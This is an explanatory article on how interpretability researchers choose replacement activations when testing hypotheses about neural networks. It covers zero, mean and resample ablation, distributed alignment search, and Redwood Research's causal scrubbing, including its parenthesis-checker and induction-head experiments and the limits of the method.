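# Natural or random values: choosing what to put into a neural network when testing an interpretability hypothesis

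## What value to put in: interventions and natural activations

Mechanistic interpretability research explains how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal parts. In its standard experiment, called an intervention, a researcher runs the network on some input, overwrites part of its internal state midway, lets the remaining computation run, and checks whether the output matches a hypothesis's prediction. The researcher can take the replacement values from states the network reaches on ordinary inputs, draw them at random, or set them to zero, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among several settings that change results and that papers often leave implicit.

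### Activations, the residual stream and circuits

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component: attention heads, which bring in information from the current and earlier token positions, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which then transforms the vector at each position separately. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes for one input at a particular layer, component and token position. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use "neuron" only for a single number inside the feed-forward block, after its nonlinear function.

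Each component adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at token position $t$ and layer $l$ as

$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where $z$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of the attention heads and $m$ the output of the feed-forward block. After the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into one score per possible next token, a *logit*, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

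The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while a single attention head typically works with 64 or 128. Components can therefore use separate directions of the stream without disturbing each other. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) adds that the stream has no privileged basis: if the stream is rotated and every matrix that touches it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. So there is no particular reason for one coordinate to stand for one concept, which makes it harder to replace only the part of an activation that encodes something.

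A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that is hypothesised to carry out some behaviour. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines it as the path through a model's components that computes the behaviour, and notes that the specifics vary with context. Researchers usually test a circuit by leaving it unchanged, replacing the activations of everything else, and measuring how closely the output matches that of the intact network. That closeness is the circuit's *faithfulness*. A faithfulness score always depends on the replacement values, whether or not the paper mentions them.

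### How a patching experiment runs

In *activation patching* the replacement comes from another run of the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, ask which parts of a model are responsible for completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Their procedure goes like this:

1. Choose two similar prompts that differ in one key fact, here "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
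2. Choose the activations to test, for example the output of one feed-forward block.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
4. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, write the saved activations over its own at the chosen place, and let the later layers compute from there.
5. See how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" have moved.
6. Repeat for the other layers or components.

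The Louvre prompt is the *donor*, the Colosseum prompt is the *recipient*, and the vector moved between them is the *intervention value*. Other papers call the two prompts source and destination, source and base, or clean and corrupted. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls this replacement a hard intervention, which means replacing the function that normally computes a variable with a constant. Under the standard reading, which *PatchLens* (2026) gives for a similar pair of prompts, a shift in the output towards the donor's answer means that the activation was causally sufficient to produce that answer in the recipient's context.

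The choice of donor determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda vary the donor while keeping the recipient the same. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model stores the language of the prompt, while patching in activations from the Louvre prompt shows where it stores the landmark and recalls its city. The experiment cannot detect what the two prompts share. For example, a swap between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not reveal a component that responds to political leaders in general, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

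The direction of copying also matters. *Denoising* copies activations from a run where the behaviour works into one where it doesn't, to test what is sufficient to restore it. *Noising* copies them in the opposite direction, to test what is necessary. If the output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still broken, but breaking either one destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one has no effect, so noising them one at a time finds neither.

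Real models contain something like the second arrangement. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, McGrath and colleagues found that when they knocked out one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution. Feed-forward blocks that normally lower the answer's logit also lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where the effect was largest. A small effect from an intervention is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

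### The replacement values

| Name | What the researcher writes in |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros |
| Mean ablation | The average activation at that place over a stated set of inputs |
| Gaussian noise | The activation from a run with random noise added to the input embeddings |
| Resample ablation (random donor) | The activation from a randomly drawn input |
| Matched donor | The activation from an input chosen to differ from the recipient in one respect |
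| Mean-difference vector | The recipient's own activation plus the difference between two group averages |

Zeros are the easiest values to implement but the hardest to justify, because zero doesn't mean "absent" in a typical network. McGrath and colleagues note that a zeroed activation is usually outside what a network encounters, unless layers were randomly dropped during its training. Noise has a similar problem, and two ways of using it are easy to confuse. Causal tracing, which made noise popular, uses it to corrupt the recipient run and then patches clean activations back in, while noise ablation patches the corrupted activation into a normal run.

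Mean and random-donor ablations remove less information. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete the information that varies across the reference set, keep whatever is constant across it, and hold the model closer to its usual activations. If every input in the set is an English sentence of the same form, the ablation keeps the information that the text is English. The reference set is therefore part of the ablation's definition, and "we mean-ablated the head" is an incomplete description without it.

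Mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling inserts many real activations one at a time and averages their *effects*. Suppose a component outputs −1 on half of all inputs and +1 on the other half, and a later layer squares that output. Mean ablation inserts 0, a value the component never produces, and the later layer outputs 0. With any random donor, the later layer outputs 1, as it does in normal operation. However, resampling is noisier, and McGrath and colleagues still saw substantial variance from one donor prompt to the next when they used 15. Causal scrubbing, a hypothesis-testing method introduced in 2022 with an argument against both zeros and means, did the most to establish the use of random donors.

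Researchers now tend to use replacements that look like real data. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that output mathematical formulas, tries to avoid the shifts that zeros and noise cause by using means over 1,000 training equations, as well as single donors in which the closest related symbol replaces the one being tested. Donors can also serve as controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each matched donor with a second donor that follows the same rule but has different, randomly drawn tokens. As a separate control, it patches randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. It attributes an effect to the circuit only when the matched donor outperforms both controls.

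To use a mean-difference vector, a researcher averages activations over inputs with some property, subtracts the average over inputs without it, and adds the result to the recipient's activation. This shifts the activation instead of replacing it, so the recipient keeps everything else it had. The researcher chooses the size of the shift, and some choose large ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

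### Swapping part of an activation

A hypothesis is often more specific than "this vector matters". For example, it may be that the network follows a small algorithm with named variables, and that part of an activation encodes one of them. An *interchange intervention* tests this kind of hypothesis by replacing that part of the activation with the same part from a donor. The network's output is then compared with the algorithm's output when the variable takes the donor's value. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the two outputs agree.

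Which part, though, if single coordinates don't line up with concepts? Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, answer with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the part by gradient descent. With $h_{\text{rec}}$ and $h_{\text{don}}$ for the recipient's and donor's activations, the altered activation is

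$$\hat h = R^{-1}\big((I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{rec}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{don}}\big)$$

Here $R$ is a rotation, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects coordinates. The formula rotates both activations, takes the selected coordinates from the donor and the others from the recipient, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts only $R$, not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. In the original method, the researcher must find the number of selected coordinates by trial and error. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number along with $R$.

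In a small example from Geiger and colleagues, a network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to output True only when both are 1. Its first layer rotates the input pair by 20 degrees to give two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and it outputs True when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. Suppose the hypothesis is that $h_1$ encodes the first input and $h_2$ the second. The recipient (0, 1) has neuron values (−0.34, 0.94), and the donor (1, 1) has (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the recipient's $h_1$ with the donor's gives (0.60, 0.94) and a score of −0.26, so the network outputs False. The hypothesis predicted True, because both inputs should now count as 1. If the 20-degree rotation is undone before the swap, the two activations become (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the swap yields (1, 1). Rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28) and a score of 0.08, so the network outputs True, as predicted. The network does implement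 the hypothesized algorithm, but in a rotated basis that a neuron-by-neuron test cannot find.

The gain carries over to trained networks. On a task where a network judges whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, DAS reached 100% accuracy, compared with 60% for a brute-force search over groups of neurons. But Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform the task at chance. DAS failed on small ones, but its accuracy rose as they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. Given enough dimensions to search, the method can find directions that produce the predicted outputs even in a network that has learned nothing, so a high score needs other evidence to support it.

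### Three meanings of "natural"

The *natural distribution* is the distribution of activations that the unmodified network produces on a stated set of inputs. Researchers often picture it as a surface or region in activation space, the *data manifold*, and call a state on-manifold if it lies there and off-manifold if it doesn't. This picture is idealised, since real inputs supply only scattered points and researchers have to decide where the region ends. *Divergence* is the departure of an altered activation from the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues observe that causal interventions rely on the assumption that the states they create are realistic for the model, which researchers often don't test.

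"Realistic" can mean at least three things, which papers tend to run together.

A state has *marginal* naturalness if the network has produced each part's value before, and *joint* naturalness if it has produced those values together. The small True/False network has four possible inputs, which give the natural states (0, 0), (0.94, 0.34), (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). The failed swap produced (0.60, 0.94), which is only marginally natural because each neuron takes its value on some input, but no input gives both values together.

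Grant and colleagues prove that this is close to unavoidable. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius $r$, with one state at $(r, 0)$ from the centre and another at $(0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. For every shape except a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, some combination of this kind falls outside the shape. A rotation might turn a region into such a box, but the DAS training objective does not require such a rotation because it scores only outputs.

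*Conditional* naturalness is about how well the new value fits the particular run that receives it. Suppose we copy the entire residual-stream vector at the last token of the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt. All its coordinates occurred together in the Louvre run, so the vector passes the joint test. But the earlier token positions still carry activations for "Colosseum", and later attention heads also take input from those positions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the possibility that the clean value is incompatible with the corrupted context among the limits of patching.

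Taken literally, the conditional standard rules out every intervention. A network's forward pass is deterministic, so each recipient has only one natural value at each place, the one already there. A usable version holds only some features of the recipient fixed, such as its grammar or topic, and requires that the new value occur among inputs that share them. Using matched donors is an informal attempt to meet this standard.

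Replacing a single part's activations with those from a random donor input guarantees only marginal naturalness, meaning that the replacement is natural on its own but may not be natural in combination with the network's other activations. McGrath and colleagues call this method, resample ablation, probably the most principled option because every replacement is a naturally occurring set of activations. But if the replacement is one layer's output, the network then adds it to a residual stream that still comes from the recipient input, and the sum may be one that no real input would produce.

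### Two features that nearly always agree

Unnatural combinations can be useful because natural data can leave two hypotheses almost indistinguishable. Suppose an activation encodes two binary features, A and B, and we want to know which one the model's output follows. Each feature is 1 on half of all inputs, and they agree on 90% of inputs. Only states where the features disagree can separate the two hypotheses, and these occur on just 10% of natural inputs. If a researcher sets A and B from independently drawn donors, the features disagree half the time.

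| Where 1,000 test states come from | States that separate A from B | Score of the wrong hypothesis | Combinations the network never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 90% agreement | about 100 | about 90% | 0 |
| Independent resampling, 90% agreement | about 500 | about 50% | 0 |
| Natural, perfect agreement | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Independent resampling, perfect agreement | about 500 | about 50% | about 500 |

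The score column shows that a wrong hypothesis can score well on natural states. If the model uses A, the hypothesis that it uses B still predicts the output on 90% of them, a match that would look respectable in many papers.

If A and B agree on 90% of inputs, a researcher with 10,000 inputs can test on just the roughly 1,000 where they disagree. Resampling produces the same combinations from less data by making them more frequent than they are naturally. The two methods are equivalent only if the activation contains nothing besides A and B. In a real network, A and B each carry other information with them, so a disagreeing state assembled from two donor inputs may differ from one that a real input produces.

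When A and B agree on every natural state, natural states can't distinguish "uses A" from "uses B", and any state that could is one the network never reached. Testing on those separating states may not favor either hypothesis. Suppose the network outputs 1 only when A *and* B are both 1. On natural states, this matches both hypotheses perfectly. On the separating states, the output is always 0, so "uses A" and "uses B" each score 75% over the full resampled set. Training never shaped the network's response to the separating states, so this result may be an accident of how the network extrapolates, though it would still be a true fact about the function the network computes.

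Natural values support claims about normal operation because the results come from states the network reaches in ordinary use. Random values test more of what the hypothesis implies, because "the model uses A" is a claim about what happens when A changes and B stays fixed. But results from random values are ambiguous. A failed prediction may mean that the hypothesis is wrong, or only that the network behaves oddly off the manifold. A successful prediction may depend on a hidden pathway, which is computation that is inactive on natural inputs but was switched on by the intervention.

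People who explain models of tabular data have argued for years over the same choice when computing Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the input features. The method has to fill in "absent" features with some value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) considers a model that depends on body-mass index but not on weight. If the method fills in only values that fit the known ones, weight still receives credit, because it carries information about body-mass index. Filling in values regardless of fit can show which of the two features the model depends on, but it produces some improbable patients. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) tests a case close to the two-feature example, with a model whose output equals its first input. When the correlation between the inputs is 0.99, the natural region becomes sparse, and the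 on-manifold method that the paper proposes can give unintuitive explanations. The vocabulary in this literature can be confusing, because *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses "joint-marginal" for sampling that draws every absent feature independently, which is nearly the opposite of what "joint" means above.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends, as a rule of thumb, ignoring correlations between input features when the aim is to explain the model and respecting them when the aim is to explore relationships in the data. This rule doesn't fully apply inside a network. Anyone can enter a height and weight that no patient has, and the model will return a prediction, so its behaviour on such inputs is part of what it does for users. But a middle layer receives only what the earlier layers produce, so if no input leads to a given internal state, the network can reach that state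 only through an intervention.

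## Causal scrubbing: random resampling within a hypothesis

Replacing one component's output with its value on a random donor tests only whether that component carries relevant information. Most hypotheses also specify what several components compute and how the results combine. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses such a hypothesis to choose the donors. It swaps in activations from randomly drawn inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

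### Two graphs and a map between them

The procedure starts from a behaviour, usually that a network has a low loss (the error that training minimises) on some dataset. A formal hypothesis about that behaviour has three parts:

- The *model graph* lays out the network's computation as nodes, with edges showing which results feed into which nodes. Researchers can split or merge nodes freely, provided that the graph still gives the network's result on every input in the dataset.
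- The *interpretation graph* is a smaller graph of steps that a person can understand.
- The *correspondence* pairs each node of the interpretation graph with a node of its own in the model graph. Where two interpretation nodes share an edge, their partners must share one too.

Under the hypothesis, model nodes that aren't paired with an interpretation node are unimportant. The correspondence doesn't specify which activation represents which value, so causal scrubbing tests a weaker claim, that if two inputs give the same value at an interpretation node, their activations at the paired model node are interchangeable. Redwood Research concedes that this test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

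In the post's example, each input consists of three numbers and a true/false label. Under the hypothesis, node A checks whether the first number is above 3, node B does the same for the second number, and node D is true if either check succeeds. Node C also feeds into D, but under the hypothesis neither C nor the third number matters.

The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are both labelled True. The first number is above 3 in both, so A's activations are interchangeable. D is true in both, so its activations are interchangeable too. B's are not, because the second number is above 3 only in the first input. C's activation can come from any input.

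Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted kinds of swap in a single run, working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7), and keep its label for computing the loss.
2. D is true for this input, so draw a random input for which D is also true, say (8, 0, 4).
3. For (8, 0, 4), the first check succeeds and the second fails. For A, draw a random input whose first number is above 3, say (9, 1, 2). For B, draw one whose second number is not above 3, say (7, 2, 5).
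4. Compute A from the 9, with the second and third numbers of an unrelated input. Compute B from the 2, with the first and third numbers of another unrelated input. Take C's activation from yet another.
5. Compute D and the rest of the network from these activations, and measure the loss against the reference input's label.

The network computes its output from pieces of five inputs, none of which is the reference. The researcher repeats the procedure many times and compares the average loss with the ordinary loss. In the comments under the post, one project participant argued that a simpler method would not have been enough, because only applying every intervention at once yields a single number for the whole explanation.

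### The case against zeros and means

Redwood Research's argument for random donors starts with what it means for a module not to matter. Researchers usually mean that the module's activations carry no information relevant to the task. The network may still need those activations to have their usual size and spread. Replacing them with huge numbers would test the stronger claim that the network never uses them, and it would wreck almost any real model.

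A random donor tests this claim directly because, over many draws, the module's activations keep their usual distribution but lose their connection to the current input. Replacing the activations with zeros or their mean also removes their variation, so it tests the effect of replacing the module with a constant. That is the right test for a researcher who wants to prune the module, but not for a claim about what information the existing network uses.

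Inserting a constant can bias the output as well as take the network off its usual distribution. *Causal scrubbing: Appendix* describes a hypothetical model that predicts a number, and predicts a larger one when a certain module's output is set to its mean. The module is irrelevant on the data under study, but because the inserted value raises the prediction, mean ablation will seem to do harm on examples where the model already predicts too high and to help where it predicts too low. Later work still inserts a constant, but uses an optimiser to choose the one that does the least damage.

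The appendix's other example is a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The model normally computes its output from M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, it uses M3 as a backup and performs almost as well. If M2's average output is zero, zero ablation and mean ablation both have the same effect on the rest of the network as dropout. The model switches to M3, performance hardly changes, and M2 appears irrelevant. With a random donor, M2 remains active but supplies information about the wrong input, so the model doesn't switch to M3. Performance falls, which correctly shows that the model was relying on M2.

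This example is somewhat unrealistic, according to the appendix, but real models have backups too. McGrath and colleagues, who also favour resampling, used random donors in the Hydra Effect experiments, and later layers still compensated for a missing attention layer. So a random donor avoids the dropout signal in the toy model but doesn't reliably keep a backup inactive in a trained model.

### What the swaps preserve

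Whether randomly drawn replacements are natural together depends on the hypothesis, and the appendix proves exactly how.

Its first result is that, under scrubbing, the values arriving at each node of the interpretation graph have the same joint distribution as they would if the whole graph ran on one real input. In the example, the pair arriving at D is "true, false" exactly as often as in the dataset. Step 3 ensures this by matching A and B to the same input, (8, 0, 4). If A and B each had to match only the fact that D is true, both could come out false, which would make D false as well. The proof relies on the fact that if a random input is replaced by a random member of its equivalence class, the result still follows the dataset's distribution.

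The second result is that, of all the ways to mix inputs that satisfy this condition, scrubbing produces the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most random one. The proof moves back through the graph one node at a time. Let $x$ be the values entering a node, $y$ the value leaving it, and $z$ the values on the other paths at that stage. Since $y$ is a function of $x$,

$$H(x,z) = H(y,z) + H(x) - H(y) - I(x;z \mid y)$$

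where $H$ is entropy and $I(x;z \mid y)$ is the information that $x$ and $z$ share once $y$ is known. The first result fixes $H(x)$ and $H(y)$, and the previous step of the proof has already made $H(y,z)$ as large as possible. The total is therefore largest when $I(x;z \mid y)$ is zero. Scrubbing makes it zero because it draws $x$ by looking only at $y$. Separate branches of the computation keep only the correlations that the interpretation's own values carry, and lose all others.

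The guarantee covers the interpretation's values, such as "true" and "false", but not the vectors inside the network. Suppose the first and second numbers in the dataset never differ by more than 1. Scrubbing may still give A an activation from an input that starts with 9 and B an activation from an input whose second number is 4. The pair "true, true" is common in the dataset, but no input starts with 9 and then 4. If A's activation also reflects how far the number is above 3, D receives a pair of vectors that the network has never produced.

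If the loss rises after resampling, the score doesn't show whether the hypothesis is incomplete or the network failed on a combination that the experimenter made up. More detailed hypotheses make the problem worse because each extra claim allows more swaps.

### How many donors for the unimportant parts?

The hypothesis allows any donor for unimportant nodes, but the experimenter must still decide whether these nodes share a donor. Suppose R and S are unimportant inputs to one important node, and X and Y to another. The experimenter could use one donor for all four activations, one for each pair, or one for each activation. According to the appendix, all three are reasonable experiments that test slightly different hypotheses. Drawing donors independently permits more swaps, so it tests a more specific hypothesis.

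The default is one donor per pair. Unimportant inputs to the same node share a donor, while those feeding different nodes get different ones.

Giving every unimportant node a separate donor would be hard to define, because a researcher can draw an attention layer as one node or as eight, one for each head, and that choice would change the experiment. Causal scrubbing's developers also don't want that much independence. They think inputs should remain "somewhat reasonable", with some of the correlations found in the training distribution, "though we're not sure exactly which ones matter". With separate donors, they expect they would immediately want to add claims about which nodes belong together, to keep the loss from becoming very high.

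Causal scrubbing's interventions are therefore not derived entirely mechanically. The formal hypothesis determines which values must agree, but a convention determines how much of the remaining correlation is kept, and that convention is based partly on a judgement about what the network can tolerate.

### Testing a parenthesis checker

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, the longer write-up by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, applies the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each, and it classifies 99.99% of the randomly generated test strings correctly.

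Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that the network scans a string from right to left and tracks the nesting depth, which goes up at each ")" and down at each "(". A balanced string must end at depth zero and never go below it. They thought heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked the final depth, and head 2.1 checked that the depth never went below zero (the numbers give the layer and the head, counting from zero).

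To test this, causal scrubbing draws a reference string and then a separate donor string for each of the three heads. The donors for heads 1.0 and 2.0 must agree with the reference on whether the string has equal numbers of "(" and ")". The donor for head 2.1 must agree on whether the depth ever goes below zero. Everything else that feeds the final classification comes from an unrestricted random donor.

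The score is the share of *loss recovered*:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact network's loss and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after all the swaps. $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the researchers randomly reassign the correct labels among the network's outputs. The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if the scrubbed loss equals the shuffled loss. It can be negative or exceed 100%.

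| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| None (shuffled labels) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| 1.0 and 2.0 check for equal counts; 2.1 checks depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| As above, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Second hypothesis, plus where 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
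| Second hypothesis, plus how 2.1 checks each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| As above, with a more accurate account of the depth signal | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Combined account of all three heads | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The baseline makes these respectable-looking scores hard to interpret. The intact network is very confident, so shuffling the labels makes it confidently wrong on many strings, which raises the loss far more than uncertain predictions would. About 26% of the random strings are balanced. A guesser that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57 (using natural logarithms) and score about 87%. By this measure, the combined hypothesis does worse than that guesser.

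Chan and colleagues note that the shuffled loss is higher than that of a calibrated guess. They chose it because they want to explain why the network makes its particular guesses, and they warn that the percentage means little as a fraction. The combined hypothesis looks better when measured by accuracy, scoring 82% compared with about 74% for answering "unbalanced" every time. The scores are most useful for comparing hypotheses about the same network. For example, the rise from 88% to 93% is good evidence that heads 1.0 and 2.0 respond to the first parenthesis as well as to the counts.

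The account of head 2.1 scores lower partly because it gives the head a separate donor at each position of the string, up to 40 in all. Each donor must agree with the head's own donor only on the depth test at that position. But some inputs that pass the test at a position still carry a weak sign of imbalance there, and one such sign is enough to make the head signal "unbalanced". If 3% of eligible donors carried such a sign, a 40-position string would receive at least one about 70% of the time. The scrubbed network does lean heavily towards "unbalanced", with a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings. A small error in describing a single position becomes a large one because scrubbing draws the positions independently, whereas the positions of a real balanced string all come from the same string.

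Additional donors can also *raise* the score. The activation at each position is a sum of several components' outputs, and Chan and colleagues tried drawing those outputs separately:

| Donors per position | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 4 | 84% |

The four-donor hypothesis makes the most specific claims, so it should have been the hardest to satisfy. It scored highest because the stray sign of imbalance is spread over several outputs, and taking those outputs from different strings obscures it. Chan and colleagues don't accept the improvement as legitimate, because a hypothesis that permits separate draws also permits drawing everything from one string, and that version scores 77%.

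### Testing induction heads

The second case is a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward blocks. *Induction heads* help a model continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appears early in a passage and the text later reaches "Durs", an induction head attends to what followed "Durs" the first time and raises the probability of "ley".

In the standard account, the previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head in the second layer compares its current token with these records and copies the token at the matching position. To find the match, it compares a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each earlier position. The *value* vector carries the information it copies. The account therefore predicts that queries and values depend only on the tokens themselves, while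 keys depend on the previous-token head.

Chan and colleagues tested these claims at tokens after which induction tends to help. The intact model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the induction heads' outputs with those from another sequence. The score is the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis restores. For each example, they used one donor sequence for all the swaps, whereas the test of the combined parenthesis hypothesis mixed as many as 51 inputs. Percentages from this experiment can't be compared with those from the parenthesis experiment, because both the baseline and the donor rule differ.

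| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads in the query and returns to the earlier key | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

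The standard account captures only about a third of what these heads contribute. It falls short partly because it omits that the heads match stretches of text longer than a single token.

Another part of the work shows that combining natural values can produce an unnatural result. Three first-layer heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. The positions of those copies vary from text to text, but each head's output for a given token barely changes, because every copy has the same embedding. At this stage the researchers were taking attention patterns from the donor sequence and applying them to the recipient. A pattern that picked out copies of a token in the donor picks out arbitrary tokens in the recipient, so the head outputs a mixture it wouldn't normally produce.

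Leaving those heads and the previous-token head intact raised the score to 91%, but made the hypothesis less specific about what they do. The researchers next rewrote the output of each of the three heads as the sum of the output it would give if it attended only to the current token and a remainder. They resampled only the remainder in the query and still recovered 86% overall. The original split into attention pattern and content was poorly suited to resampling, but a mathematically equal split isolated a part that could safely be replaced with the donor's value. Finally, the researchers handled quotation marks and a few common words separately, which raised the score to 89%.

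In a comment some months after publication, one author wrote that he had thought he knew how to interpret these scores but was in fact "pretty confused". A score like 95% would have made him sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct, but he could not tell from the team's scores whether the explanations were mostly right or too incomplete to be useful. In a later review, an author wrote that the work's main contribution was its negative results, which helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Another participant replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under scrubbing. This evidence suggests that the method can tell good explanations of very small networks from poor ones, but there is no agreed score above which an explanation counts as good enough.

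### Claims it cannot test and errors that cancel

Scrubbing requires donors that agree exactly with the recipient on the relevant feature, so it can't swap two inputs whose values on a continuous feature are merely close. If the feature is very specific, the only eligible donor may be the recipient itself, in which case the swap changes nothing and that part of the hypothesis goes untested. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about a certain first name at token positions 12, 45 and 317, followed each time by a certain surname, which probably fits only one sequence in a whole web corpus. A generator that could write new inputs with the required feature would solve this problem.

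Correlated features are a harder problem. If two features agree on every input in the dataset, they define the same groups of interchangeable inputs, so scrubbing cannot distinguish them. A strong but imperfect correlation can also hide mistakes. The first parenthesis hypothesis left out the check on the opening parenthesis and still scored 88%, and Chan and colleagues remark that nobody would have known from this result alone that the hypothesis needed improving.

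A false hypothesis can also pass because its errors cancel. Chan and colleagues describe a model in which an induction head adds 10 to the correct token's logit, an inhibiting head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head correctly predicts a total of 10 but misses the other two mechanisms.

Independent donors create a subtler version of the problem. Suppose a random error term lowers a model's performance. A researcher can write that term as the sum of two equal halves without changing the model. If the two halves come from different donors, their errors partly cancel, and the variance of the total falls by half. The scrubbed model then performs better than the real one, and this gain can offset the loss from something useful that the hypothesis omits elsewhere. The extra donors in the parenthesis experiment had the same effect.

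In the most extreme case, the hypothesis supplies knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose a model must guess the last bit of a number's hash, which it cannot compute. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in either mode. The model's best policy is to guess in easy mode and decline in hard mode, which averages 0.25 points if both modes are equally common.

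Another hypothesis, also false, is that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the *correct answer* in hard mode. For a hard input whose answer is 1, scrubbing may draw as a donor any input for which the hypothesis gives 1. Half of these are other hard inputs, where the model declines, and half are easy inputs where the model happens to guess 1. Because the donors are selected using the correct answer, the scrubbed model gets half of the hard questions right and earns an average of 5 points per hard question. Its average on easy questions drops from 0.5 to 0.25 points, but its overall average rises to about 2.6, more than ten times the real model's.

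Chan and colleagues don't expect an honest researcher to propose anything like this. They worry more about automated searches for explanations, which would exploit whatever raises the score. They propose an adversary who tries to change the score as much as possible by adding restrictions to the hypothesis, such as requiring certain parts to share a donor. A hypothesis whose score depends on ignoring a correlation would then fail. They had no solution for cases where the adversary needs to divide the network into nodes in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis. This is a serious gap, since both of their experiments required rewriting the network.

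### Swaps that should change the output

Every swap in causal scrubbing should leave the behaviour unchanged. A reader of Redwood Research's post asked about making swaps that should change the behaviour and checking that they do. In the earlier example, one could give A and B activations from inputs whose first two numbers are both below 3, and check whether D switches from true to false.

The reply was that this might be a good idea, but that such a swap could take the model "importantly off distribution". The test might then fail even though the hypothesis correctly explains how the model works on real inputs.

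That worry is fair, but it also applies to scrubbing. The test of the combined parenthesis hypothesis built its activations from up to 51 strings, and the maximum-entropy result shows that scrubbing removes every correlation the hypothesis doesn't include. The output can also change without the network entering an unnatural state. Many real inputs have two small numbers, and if A and B both come from one of them, D receives a pair of values the network has produced before. The risk depends on how the experimenter combines donors, and it arises whether or not the output should change.

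Another commenter compared the method with the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues, which include swaps that should change the output. He at first thought causal scrubbing performed a subset of these interventions, but later partly retracted this claim. Unlike interchange interventions, causal scrubbing gives different paths through the network different inputs and never compares the network's output with the hypothesis's output. He knew of hypotheses on which the two methods disagree but was unsure how common or serious these disagreements are.

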